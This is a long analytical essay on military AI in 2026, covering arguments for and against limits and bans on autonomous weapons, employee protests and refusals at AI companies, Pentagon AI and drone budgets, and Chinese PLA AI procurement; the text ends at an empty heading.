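Limits slow a military down, and a rival may not accept any. A British official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). In Ukraine, some drones can choose their own targets when jamming cuts the link to the operator. A force that insisted on human approval for every target would be unable to use these drones whenever the enemy jammed them. Even War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), which calls for mandatory testing, concedes that guardrails could put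 a military at a disadvantage against an enemy without them.

The British ministry replies that clear rules speed up adoption, because companies know what they have to prove and teams can go ahead with more confidence. This is the ministry's judgement of its own policy, but American auditors at the GAO found some support for it. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four Pentagon organisations told the auditors that they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The ministry's argument works for testing and guidance, which can save time later, but not for an outright exclusion, which deliberately gives up a capability. Supporters of an exclusion have to show that the use is too unreliable or too harmful to be worth having.

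On a classified network, outsiders usually can't see what the military asks a model to do, so they can't tell whether the military is keeping to the limits. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whom Toh and Ayoub quote, calls this a "double black box", an opaque technology inside an opaque institution. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to publish unclassified summaries of what it uses AI for and whether it has tested the systems. The GAO's review shows that outside auditors can get some answers, though it relied on what project officials chose to report.

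A developer could instead build restrictions into the model, or have its own security-cleared engineers monitor its use. Trump's order makes this difficult. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of a system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the order's policies, subject to temporary waivers. These rules may still allow restrictions promised in a contract, but they would probably prohibit a technical lock.

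Critics also ask what right a private company has to limit an elected government. Its executives are unelected and can change their minds, as those at OpenAI and Google did when they dropped earlier bans. Defenders answer that any supplier may decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks unsafe, and that the law has gaps. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, has bought smartphone location data. Toh and Ayoub argue that agencies should need a warrant for much of the personal information they buy this way. If a model can turn such data into profiles of millions of people, a contract for "any lawful use" may permit what most people would call mass surveillance.

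That is a better reason to change the law than to leave the matter to companies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the authority to set these limits belongs with Congress, and wants it to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules into statute. Horowitz adds that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. In a first step, a Senate panel approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today). A Senate bill defines the "designated commander" of such a weapon as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system.

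## The case for refusing military work and banning some weapons

More than 5,000 people have signed a 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. They asked governments for laws against such weapons and promised that in the meantime they would "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of these weapons. Turner (2026) points out in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the signers included DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and Demis Hassabis, who ran it.

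The pledge combines two positions that people also hold separately. One is that researchers, employees and companies should refuse to build some or all military AI. The other is that the law should prohibit weapons that choose human targets on their own. An engineer can support such a ban and still be willing to sell logistics software to an army.

### What a ban would cover

The best-known proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An autonomous weapon strikes whatever fits a general "target profile", and the ICRC stresses that the user doesn't choose, or even know, exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where.

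In its March position paper, the ICRC (2026) calls for a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain, and those that target people directly. All other autonomous weapons could attack only certain types of target, for a limited time and in a limited area, where no civilians are present and a person can step in and switch them off. Under these rules, a naval gun that shoots down missiles could probably stay in service. In August the ICRC (2026) said that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

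UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and "politically unacceptable", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). In 2023 he and the ICRC's president asked states to agree a treaty by 2026. The campaign group Human Rights Watch has asked for a broader ban on developing, producing or using any "fully autonomous" weapon.

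### Who answers for the machine's choice

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, sets out the most influential argument for a ban. It imagines a pilotless aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly. It recognises that the soldiers want to surrender but bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

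Sparrow argues that nobody can be held responsible for the machine's attack. Neither the programmers nor the officer who launched it could have known what it would do, because it learns from experience and acts on its own reasons. Punishing the machine itself makes no sense. But Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, both because we owe our enemies at least that much respect and because courts could not otherwise prosecute war crimes. Every war has accidents that are nobody's fault, but Sparrow thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that would typically leave nobody to blame.

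Human Rights Watch (2015) made a similar argument about the law. Courts can convict commanders who knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A robot has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime for the commander to prevent. Prosecutors would also struggle to convict a programmer who neither intended nor foresaw a killing by the robot.

The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible because they decide to launch the weapon. An officer who sends a machine into a town, knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians, commits a serious wrong whatever the machine then does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) adds that programmers control when and how a system learns, and can predict its general behaviour well enough to be held responsible for it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest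 that someone of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

These replies work well for the weapons that armies have now. Sparrow agrees that a missile which merely pursues its target raises no new moral question. The replies are less convincing for a system that passes its tests, is deployed with a careful officer's approval and then does something nobody foresaw. A blank cheque would give a court someone to try, and might make senior officers more cautious. But *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's objection that this would hold officers responsible for actions "over which they had no control". The argument therefore supports the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons much better than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

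Requiring a person to approve every strike is a simple way to avoid the problem. Sparrow expected that rule to erode, because the reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons to let them fire by themselves. As combat gets faster, the human operator becomes a handicap. Advocates of rapid adoption also expect the rule to erode, and they recommend dropping it.

### Dignity

Some opponents would object to these weapons even if they never made a mistake. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Peter Asaro argues that people must not delegate the decision to kill to a machine. Asaro is a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on the issue. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of unmanned systems to apply force in policing an "affront to human dignity", as the ICRC's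 *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) records. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch also expects the police to use autonomous weapons, so its objections apply in peacetime as well as in war.

One argument for banning autonomous weapons is that a person deserves to have another human consider whether they must die. An autonomous weapon only checks whether the person matches a profile. The objection would still apply if better software made the match more accurate.

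But much of ordinary warfare fails the same test. A gunner who shells a position 20 kilometres away has not considered the individual people in it. Sharkey (2018) shares many of the campaigners' concerns but advises them not to rely on dignity alone, because the word is ambiguous and other weapons also compromise dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues instead that dignity should come first.

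Sharkey's advice seems right to me as a matter of persuasion.

 Someone who accepts artillery needs a further reason to reject a machine that is equally impersonal and perhaps more accurate.

### Distinction and proportionality

In the laws of war, distinction is the duty to attack only military targets, and proportionality is the duty to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, Asaro argues that both rules implicitly require a human to make the judgement.

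The hard cases of distinction depend on what people intend. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier about to surrender. Proportionality is harder still, because there is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The value of destroying a bridge may change within an hour if the enemy retreats by another road.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the best-known reply in 2010. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure, even if it was destroyed while waiting. Arkin thought that robots might eventually behave better than people do, though not perfectly. Robert Work's "moral imperative" to explore autonomous weapons rests on the same hope. *Crimes of Dispassion* objects that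 such accounts idealise the technology, and that killing by machine also weakens the moral restraint of the people who order it.

Arkin's reply is strong where targets are easy to recognise and civilians are rare, as with warships at sea. It shows that a permanent ban can't rest only on the claim that machines will always be worse at distinction. It is much weaker on proportionality. A commander can decide in advance how much harm to civilians a target would justify, but that decision goes out of date as the battle changes, which is a good reason for the ICRC's proposed limits on how long and how widely a weapon may operate.

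### Cheap force

Sparrow noted that armed forces want robots because robots cost less than crewed systems and spare leaders the political backlash that follows soldiers' deaths. Opponents fear that leaders will go to war more readily for the same reasons. They also expect the weapons to spread. A piloted drone needs an operator, but one person could launch thousands of autonomous drones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. In a passage Turner quotes, he and several colleagues warned that these weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction".

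Human Rights Watch (2025) cites a UN report that loitering munitions, which circle while searching for a target, "hunted down and remotely engaged" fighters in Libya. The phrase leaves open whether a person approved the strikes.

Cruise missiles and piloted drones already let a state attack without risking its own troops, so autonomy would extend an existing problem. Cheap weapons also help countries that are defending themselves, such as Ukraine. The argument that autonomy allows larger attacks is harder to answer, because the need for operators does limit an attack's size. A treaty would not bind armed groups, though it could stop factories from mass-producing weapons that those groups might later buy or steal. It would do less to control software that someone can load onto a commercial drone.

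### Refusing the work

Employees have occasionally changed what their companies do. In September 2025, after staff protests and a Guardian investigation into the surveillance of Palestinians, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. In February 2026, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg found records of an internal ethics review, according to Turner.

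The larger campaigns of 2026 mostly failed to stop the contracts they opposed. In late February, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their executives to keep refusing military use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. OpenAI still announced its agreement for classified work, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned.

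On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They reasoned that Google could not detect or stop harmful uses on classified networks (News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*). News of Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon came out the same day. Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare* reports that the agreement gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions.

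DeepMind's London staff then tried to form a union. In May, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members there voted to seek recognition. The laboratory's other employees had not voted, so the result is weak evidence of their views. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the organisers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore its old promise on weapons, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

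Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes. Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) expected a ballot of about 1,200 staff soon. Google maintains that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, so a win might give employees no say over military contracts.

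At least four people left Google over its military work in 2026. One was Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October and revealed that a clause in her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Google has since told staff that it won't enforce the clause against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

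### Does someone else just do it?

Critics of refusal say it hands the work to companies with fewer scruples. Palantir took over much of Project Maven after Google left, and OpenAI signed its agreement just as the Pentagon was cutting off Anthropic. Turner, a former DeepMind researcher who organised against Google's deal, accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon regardless of what Google did.

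This is a weak reply to people who refuse because they think the work is wrong, since a colleague's willingness to help with an unjust killing gives them no reason to help too. It is a much stronger reply to people who hope that refusal will stop the military from getting the technology.

Turner answers that companies could refuse together, and that a few hard-to-replace researchers have more influence than they use. Some evidence suggests that refusal has lasting effects. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 and several of its researchers had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's case. The Pentagon still signed with Google a few weeks later.

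Hassabis defends staying involved, saying that the world has become more dangerous, democracies face serious threats, and AI companies need to work with governments. Turner replies that Hassabis's involvement produced no binding limits in the Pentagon deal. Outsiders can't tell whether the terms would have been worse without him. Liguori acknowledges in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that many DeepMind employees also accept that Western countries must defend themselves against Russia and China.

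Refusal can be partial. Turner signed the April letter but disagreed with rejecting all classified work. Turner's 25-page proposal would have let Google supply AI for missile defence and logistics, but required human control over each use of force and a neutral auditor to verify it. Senior policy staff never told Turner what they thought of the proposal.

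## How much defence money goes into AI and whether it speeds up progress

Today, whether the Pentagon's money affects how fast AI improves depends on what the money buys and on how much private companies would spend without it. It certainly did when DARPA was paying for much of American AI research. Officials who want more military AI and engineers who refuse to build it often both assume that it still does.

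### Why the spending is hard to count

The US defence budget has no single line for AI. A new radar might use machine learning to tell a drone from a bird, and an analyst could fairly count the whole radar, only the software, or nothing. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, traced a $13.4 billion request for autonomous and remotely operated systems in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) to 348 budget lines. The Pentagon had never before reported such systems as a separate category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. About $9.4 billion of the request was for aircraft, including some that a person flies from the ground and that may contain very little AI.

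Counting contracts can also mismeasure AI spending. Brookings, a think tank, searched for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. This method misses machine-learning contracts described as "data analytics", and it includes contracts that mention AI only because the term is fashionable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) distinguishes purchases that an agency directs from those that a vendor drives. If a vendor adds an AI feature to software the Army already uses, there may be no new contract to count.

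The Pentagon doesn't have a complete list of its AI projects. Its research and engineering office estimates that it knows about only 70 to 80 per cent of what the armed services are developing in fields such as AI and hypersonic weapons, according to a government audit reported by The Washington Times (2026). In 2022 the GAO found that the department's inventory of AI projects left out classified work. Published totals omit secret programmes but include ordinary hardware, so they can understate or overstate spending on AI.

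### What the Pentagon requested for 2027

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, 44 per cent more than it had for 2026, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). About $1.1 trillion was "discretionary" money, which Congress approves every year and which needs some votes from both parties in the Senate. The other $350 billion was "mandatory" money. The administration wanted Congress to pass it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party with a bare Senate majority approve spending alone.

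Most of the money for AI and drones was in the $350 billion package. The last column of the table shows what would remain of the request without that package.

| Category | Total request | Part in the $350 billion package | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and command systems | $58.5 billion | at least $46.0 billion | at most $12.5 billion |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | $39.2 billion | $14.8 billion |
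| Defences against drones | $20.6 billion | $14.4 billion | $6.2 billion |

The remaining $14.8 billion for autonomous systems is close to the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested a year earlier, so nearly all the growth in this category depended on the package.

AI research and development would get $2.2 billion, less than 4 per cent of the AI money. The $46 billion, spread over several years, would go to what the Pentagon calls an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned data centres and computing equipment. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into existing military systems and office work, and $2.3 billion would go to the Maven Smart System and a related network for coordinating strikes.

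The drone money is similar. A programme called Drone Dominance accounts for both the $39.2 billion and the $14.4 billion in the table, or $53.6 billion together. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles
- $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites against drones
- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms
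- $4.5 billion for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together
- $4.3 billion for staff, exercises and upkeep.

Only the $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent, is clearly for making drones more autonomous. Some of the other equipment on the list will also contain new software, but items such as shipping containers are not AI, regardless of their budget heading. The Department of War also uses the headings inconsistently. In one chapter of its overview, it lists the $20.6 billion as money for defences against drones, and in another it includes attack drones and a refuelling aircraft in the same sum.

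The most widely reported figure is the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in 2025. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That is about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes DAWG as a little-known office that tests equipment with American commandos, and says the increase appears to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme.

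DAWG's request appears to be mostly the same money as Drone Dominance, so adding the two would count it twice. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* puts DAWG's share of the reconciliation package at nearly 15 per cent. At a Senate hearing in May, the Republican senator Joni Ernst asked whether the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons were keeping up with this growth. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, replied that the main directive "absolutely needs updating", as The Cipher Brief reports.

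### What Congress has passed

By 5 December 2026, two months into fiscal 2027, Congress had not approved any of the increase. The government was funded until 11 December by a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending largely at the previous year's level. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reports that the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills by late November and the Senate had passed none.

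The draft bills give DAWG far less than the Pentagon wanted. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for the group and $1.4 billion for a counter-drone task force. A Senate Republican bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the armed services, and an additional $2 billion for the task force. The House's separate defence policy bill leaves out the $350 billion package. It also cuts nearly $137 million from the Air Force's programme for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, according to MeriTalk.

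Even $1 billion would be more than four times what DAWG received in 2026, but less than 2 per cent of the request.

The package now looks very unlikely to pass. The Congressional Research Service found that almost all the money requested for Drone Dominance was mandatory funding, and Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said that reconciliation was not the path for next year, although the administration still wanted $1.5 trillion for defence and was looking at "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that without the package, Congress would have to rewrite much of the ordinary defence budget to make room for drones and the package's other programmes.

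Representative Joe Courtney expects Congress to extend the stopgap into March, with exceptions that let some urgent programmes spend more, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists the main exceptions the White House has requested, which include submarines, munitions and the Golden Dome missile defence system, but not drones or AI computing.

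### Autonomous Warfare Command

Although the money is held up, the Pentagon is going ahead with a new organisation to spend it. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. It would have "service-like authorities", which probably means it could buy equipment and develop its own specialists, as the Army and Navy do, instead of relying on the services for both.

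*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. Owen West, who took leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit to run the project, is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December.

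A new combatant command requires a law, and Defense Daily describes support for it in the annual defence policy bill as tenuous. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has as secretary. He could probably create a headquarters that way, but he can't give it money that Congress hasn't approved.

### Comparison with private money

The Pentagon's contracts with the developers of frontier models are small by comparison with their other income. Suppose that over two years Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each earned the full $200 million that their 2025 contracts allow:

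- four contracts × $200 million = $800 million
- $800 million ÷ 2 years = $400 million a year.

The writer Benjamin Todd estimates in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. The contracts would come to 0.4 per cent of that, but this overstates the share because it counts the contracts of four companies against the revenue of two. The share falls to 0.2 per cent if only OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts are counted.

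The real share could be higher, because the calculation leaves out the 2026 agreements for classified networks and whatever the intelligence agencies spend in secret. But total defence income would have to be 25 times the $400 million to reach a tenth of the two companies' revenue. The Pentagon also cut Anthropic off early in 2026, and the companies' combined revenue still reached $100 billion a few months later.

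Capital spending shows the same difference in scale. Early in 2026, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors they planned to spend a total of roughly $500 billion that year, much of it on data centres, though some of Amazon's share is for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. The Pentagon's whole $46 billion computing request, which covers several years, is about 9 per cent of that one-year total. Brookings cites a much broader measure, a projection of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2026.

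Small sums can still matter if they pay for something that nobody else would. Defence money could do this in several ways.

### Research grants and their effect on private research

Defence money can speed up AI progress most directly by paying for research. The $2.2 billion that the Pentagon wants for AI research would support many university groups and small companies, and some of them work on problems that chatbot developers have little reason to study, such as recognising objects through smoke or navigating without satellite signals. But the Pentagon's request for science and technology as a whole fell by 8 per cent, to $25.7 billion, with cuts to basic and applied research. The department attributes the fall to moving $1.5 billion out of weak or non-defence projects and to extra money in 2026 that let it start some work early.

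Public research money might also lead companies to spend more of their own, or it might replace money they would have spent anyway. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tested this with data on industries in OECD countries over more than two decades, and on individual French firms. Governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would mislead. The paper therefore used changes in each country's total defence research budget, which depend more on wars and politics than on any industry's prospects. It used the share each industry usually received to predict how much of each change would reach it.

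"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research increased privately funded research in the same industry by about 4.3 per cent. Productivity also improved modestly. This is good evidence that defence research generally adds to private research instead of replacing it.

The same percentage may not hold for frontier AI. In an industry where companies spend $100 billion on research and the government spends $1 billion, a 10 per cent rise in government spending would be $100 million. If private spending then rose by 4.3 per cent, companies would add $4.3 billion, or $43 for every extra public dollar, which isn't believable. The estimate comes from industries in which governments paid for a larger share of the research, so it is a much better guide to aircraft or drones than to large language models.

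*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) studied companies more like today's drone companies. The US Air Force gives small research awards to small businesses. It used to specify the technology it wanted, but from 2018 it also held open competitions in which companies could propose anything that might be useful. The paper compared companies that Air Force evaluators scored just above the cutoff for an award with companies they scored just below it. These companies should be very similar apart from the award.

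Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital by about five percentage points, a large increase because few applicants got any. It also raised the chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme by seven or eight points. Traditional awards, for which the Air Force had specified the technology, had no such effect. Their winners mostly went on to win more awards of the same kind.

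How a defence establishment spends its money can matter more than how much it spends. Some open awards were worth only about $50,000, and they probably helped by giving a young company a military customer to show investors. An award like that would make no difference to OpenAI. Venture capital is also a rough measure of progress, since investors can fund a company whose technology never works.

### Assured demand

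A company may be more willing to build a factory if it knows the Pentagon will buy what the factory makes. In May 2026 the Pentagon promised Castelion, a start-up that makes hypersonic missiles, a two-year contract for at least 500 missiles a year once they pass their tests. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon is also asking Congress for permission to buy more than 12,000 over five years, to encourage Castelion to expand its plant with its own money. The missile isn't an AI product, but the Pentagon could make the same offer to a drone maker.

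Hegseth made this argument for the whole budget on 5 December, telling a defence conference that "if we don't have the resources, the companies will not invest" (The Straits Times' *US defence chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost*). The Senate Appropriations Committee agrees that companies need reliable orders, but its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that the administration chose the wrong way to provide them, because one-time money undercuts the "stable signals" that encourage private investment. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation package almost a year after Congress passed it.

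The appropriators have the better argument. A company that borrows for a ten-year factory needs to know about orders in the fifth year, and it can learn little about them from a single very large payment. The committee also has an interest in keeping spending within the annual bills it writes.

Assured demand matters much less for frontier models than for attack drones, which only governments buy. Frontier developers already sell their models to businesses and consumers, and would build the next one without a military order.

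### Computing, power and talent

The AI Arsenal is the part of the 2027 request most likely to affect frontier models. The Pentagon wants secure data centres for itself and the intelligence agencies, smaller centres near its regional commands, and computing equipment in containers that can travel with troops. It also wants the option to rent commercial capacity when it needs more.

Building all this would not necessarily speed up civilian AI. If advanced chips were scarce, the Pentagon would compete for them with the companies whose models it wants to use. Over several years, a large government order might persuade chipmakers to expand, but they already have orders from much larger buyers.

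Defence establishments might speed up AI progress more by providing land and electricity than by providing money. Military bases have space and security, and the Pentagon's science budget includes nuclear power projects for American bases. If a developer has the money for a data centre but has to wait years for a grid connection, a site with its own power could save it a lot of time. How much this speeds up progress depends on how many such sites companies use and whether they could have found others, which the budget documents don't show.

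Specialists are harder to add than computers, and when their number can't grow quickly, some of the extra money goes into higher salaries for the same people. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that American government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Moretti and colleagues found a more encouraging result, since the extra private research in their data came with more research jobs as well as higher pay.

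Both could be true, because students can train for a growing field over a decade, but a drone company that wants an experienced robotics engineer within a year or two will probably have to hire one from another company.

### Does military work follow the commercial frontier or hold it back?

The Pentagon's own plans suggest that it mostly follows industry in AI development. The 30-day deadline in Hegseth's January strategy runs from a model's public release, so the public gets the model first. The Pentagon describes its approach as rapidly deploying technology "developed by American industry".

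A stronger objection is that military work slows civilian research. An engineer who spends six months getting a model approved for a secret network isn't improving the next model, and classified results don't spread to other researchers as published ones do. This must happen to some extent, but the contracts are small, so military work is unlikely to take up much of the frontier developers' time. The danger is greater for a robotics start-up with 40 employees, which could spend most of its effort meeting one military customer's requirements. The winners of the traditional Air Force awards seem to be an example.

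Some military requirements could also help civilian users. A drone that has lost its radio link needs a model small enough to run on board, and better small models would be useful in farm machinery or phones. But phone makers have their own strong reasons to develop such models, so the military would not deserve all the credit for that progress.

### Frontier models

Defence spending probably has very little effect on how fast frontier models improve. The known contracts are worth less than 1 per cent of the leading developers' revenue, the defence research budget is small beside private investment, and the military mostly buys models after their release. Hegseth wants this to change, and in the same December speech he asked Congress to "empower American companies to leapfrog in superintelligence", according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

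The computing request is the main reason to think defence money might speed up AI progress. The effect could be noticeable if Congress provided $46 billion for the request and let private developers train models in the new data centres, or if military bases relieved a serious power shortage. Neither has happened. Refusing military work is therefore unlikely to slow frontier AI by depriving a developer of money, though employees may have other reasons to refuse.

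### Drones and autonomy

The case that defence money speeds up progress is much stronger for drones. Governments are the only lawful buyers of many drones, so a start-up can't easily replace a missing Pentagon order with a civilian one. The spillover studies also fit this industry better, because military research is a larger share of its total research and many of its companies are young.

The effect will be much smaller than the $54.6 billion request implied, at least in 2027. Under the draft bills, DAWG would still grow several times over, but from a low base and perhaps not before spring. Much of any new money would go into buying drones, protecting bases and moving supplies. Larger orders should make drones cheaper and more numerous quite quickly. Improving their ability to act without a person depends on the much smaller software budget and on whether the companies that win the orders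 also spend their own money on it.

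## What China, Russia, Ukraine and Europe are doing, and whether it is a race

Hegseth, Schmidt and Karp all justify moving fast by citing rivals, above all China. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are trying out AI for almost everything a military does. It is much harder to tell how well these systems work, or whether China is racing anyone. Russia and Ukraine use their software in combat, where an advantage may last only months. The larger European states are buying quickly, often from American companies.

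### China's plan for "intelligentised" war

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a move from mechanisation (better machinery) through informatisation (networks and data) to "intelligentisation", the use of AI and other new technology. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA is now working on informatisation and intelligentisation together. Under its doctrine, the PLA aims to paralyse an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts, and AI is meant to find the weak points.

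*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. The articles mostly discuss how to connect sensors to weapons, one branch's data to another's, and several AI agents to each other. Many PLA decision-makers have begun to see that this will be difficult, and that a tightly connected force gives an enemy new places to attack.

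The PLA also wants decision-support systems because it doubts its own officers, according to Probasco and colleagues. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, points out a contradiction between the PLA newspaper's repeated insistence that a human commander must make the final decision and President Xi Jinping's removal of experienced commanders. The number of pieces affirming the human commander's role rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to a summary of Lim's article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the most senior commanders, which left Xi and one other man on the Central Military Commission.

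Lim also expects the purges to make the data unreliable, because officers who fear punishment may exaggerate how ready their units are. An AI system would then turn their false reports into official-looking assessments. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that any system has failed this way.

China gets much of the technology through military-civil fusion. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Military-civil fusion, introduced by Hu Jintao in 2007, also brings civilian companies and universities into military supply, and Xi has pushed it much harder. Beijing now uses the term less in public, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, see no change in the policy's goals.

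### What the PLA's purchase notices show

The PLA publishes some of its requests for bids and the names of the winners. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts it awarded in 2023 and 2024. They counted contracts for anything that supports AI or autonomous technology, from language models to logistics systems.

State-owned arms companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA still took 11 of the top 15 places among individual organisations. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Together these companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state firms or the research institutes. Two-thirds were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues warn that many almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

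Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one tender. This part of military-civil fusion therefore looks more like a market than a system of orders from Beijing, although competition is to be expected in public tenders.

Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 per cent.

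Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. None was for a major weapons system. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted tools to produce deepfakes or to predict unrest abroad from news and social media.

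### Which models the PLA uses, and how quickly

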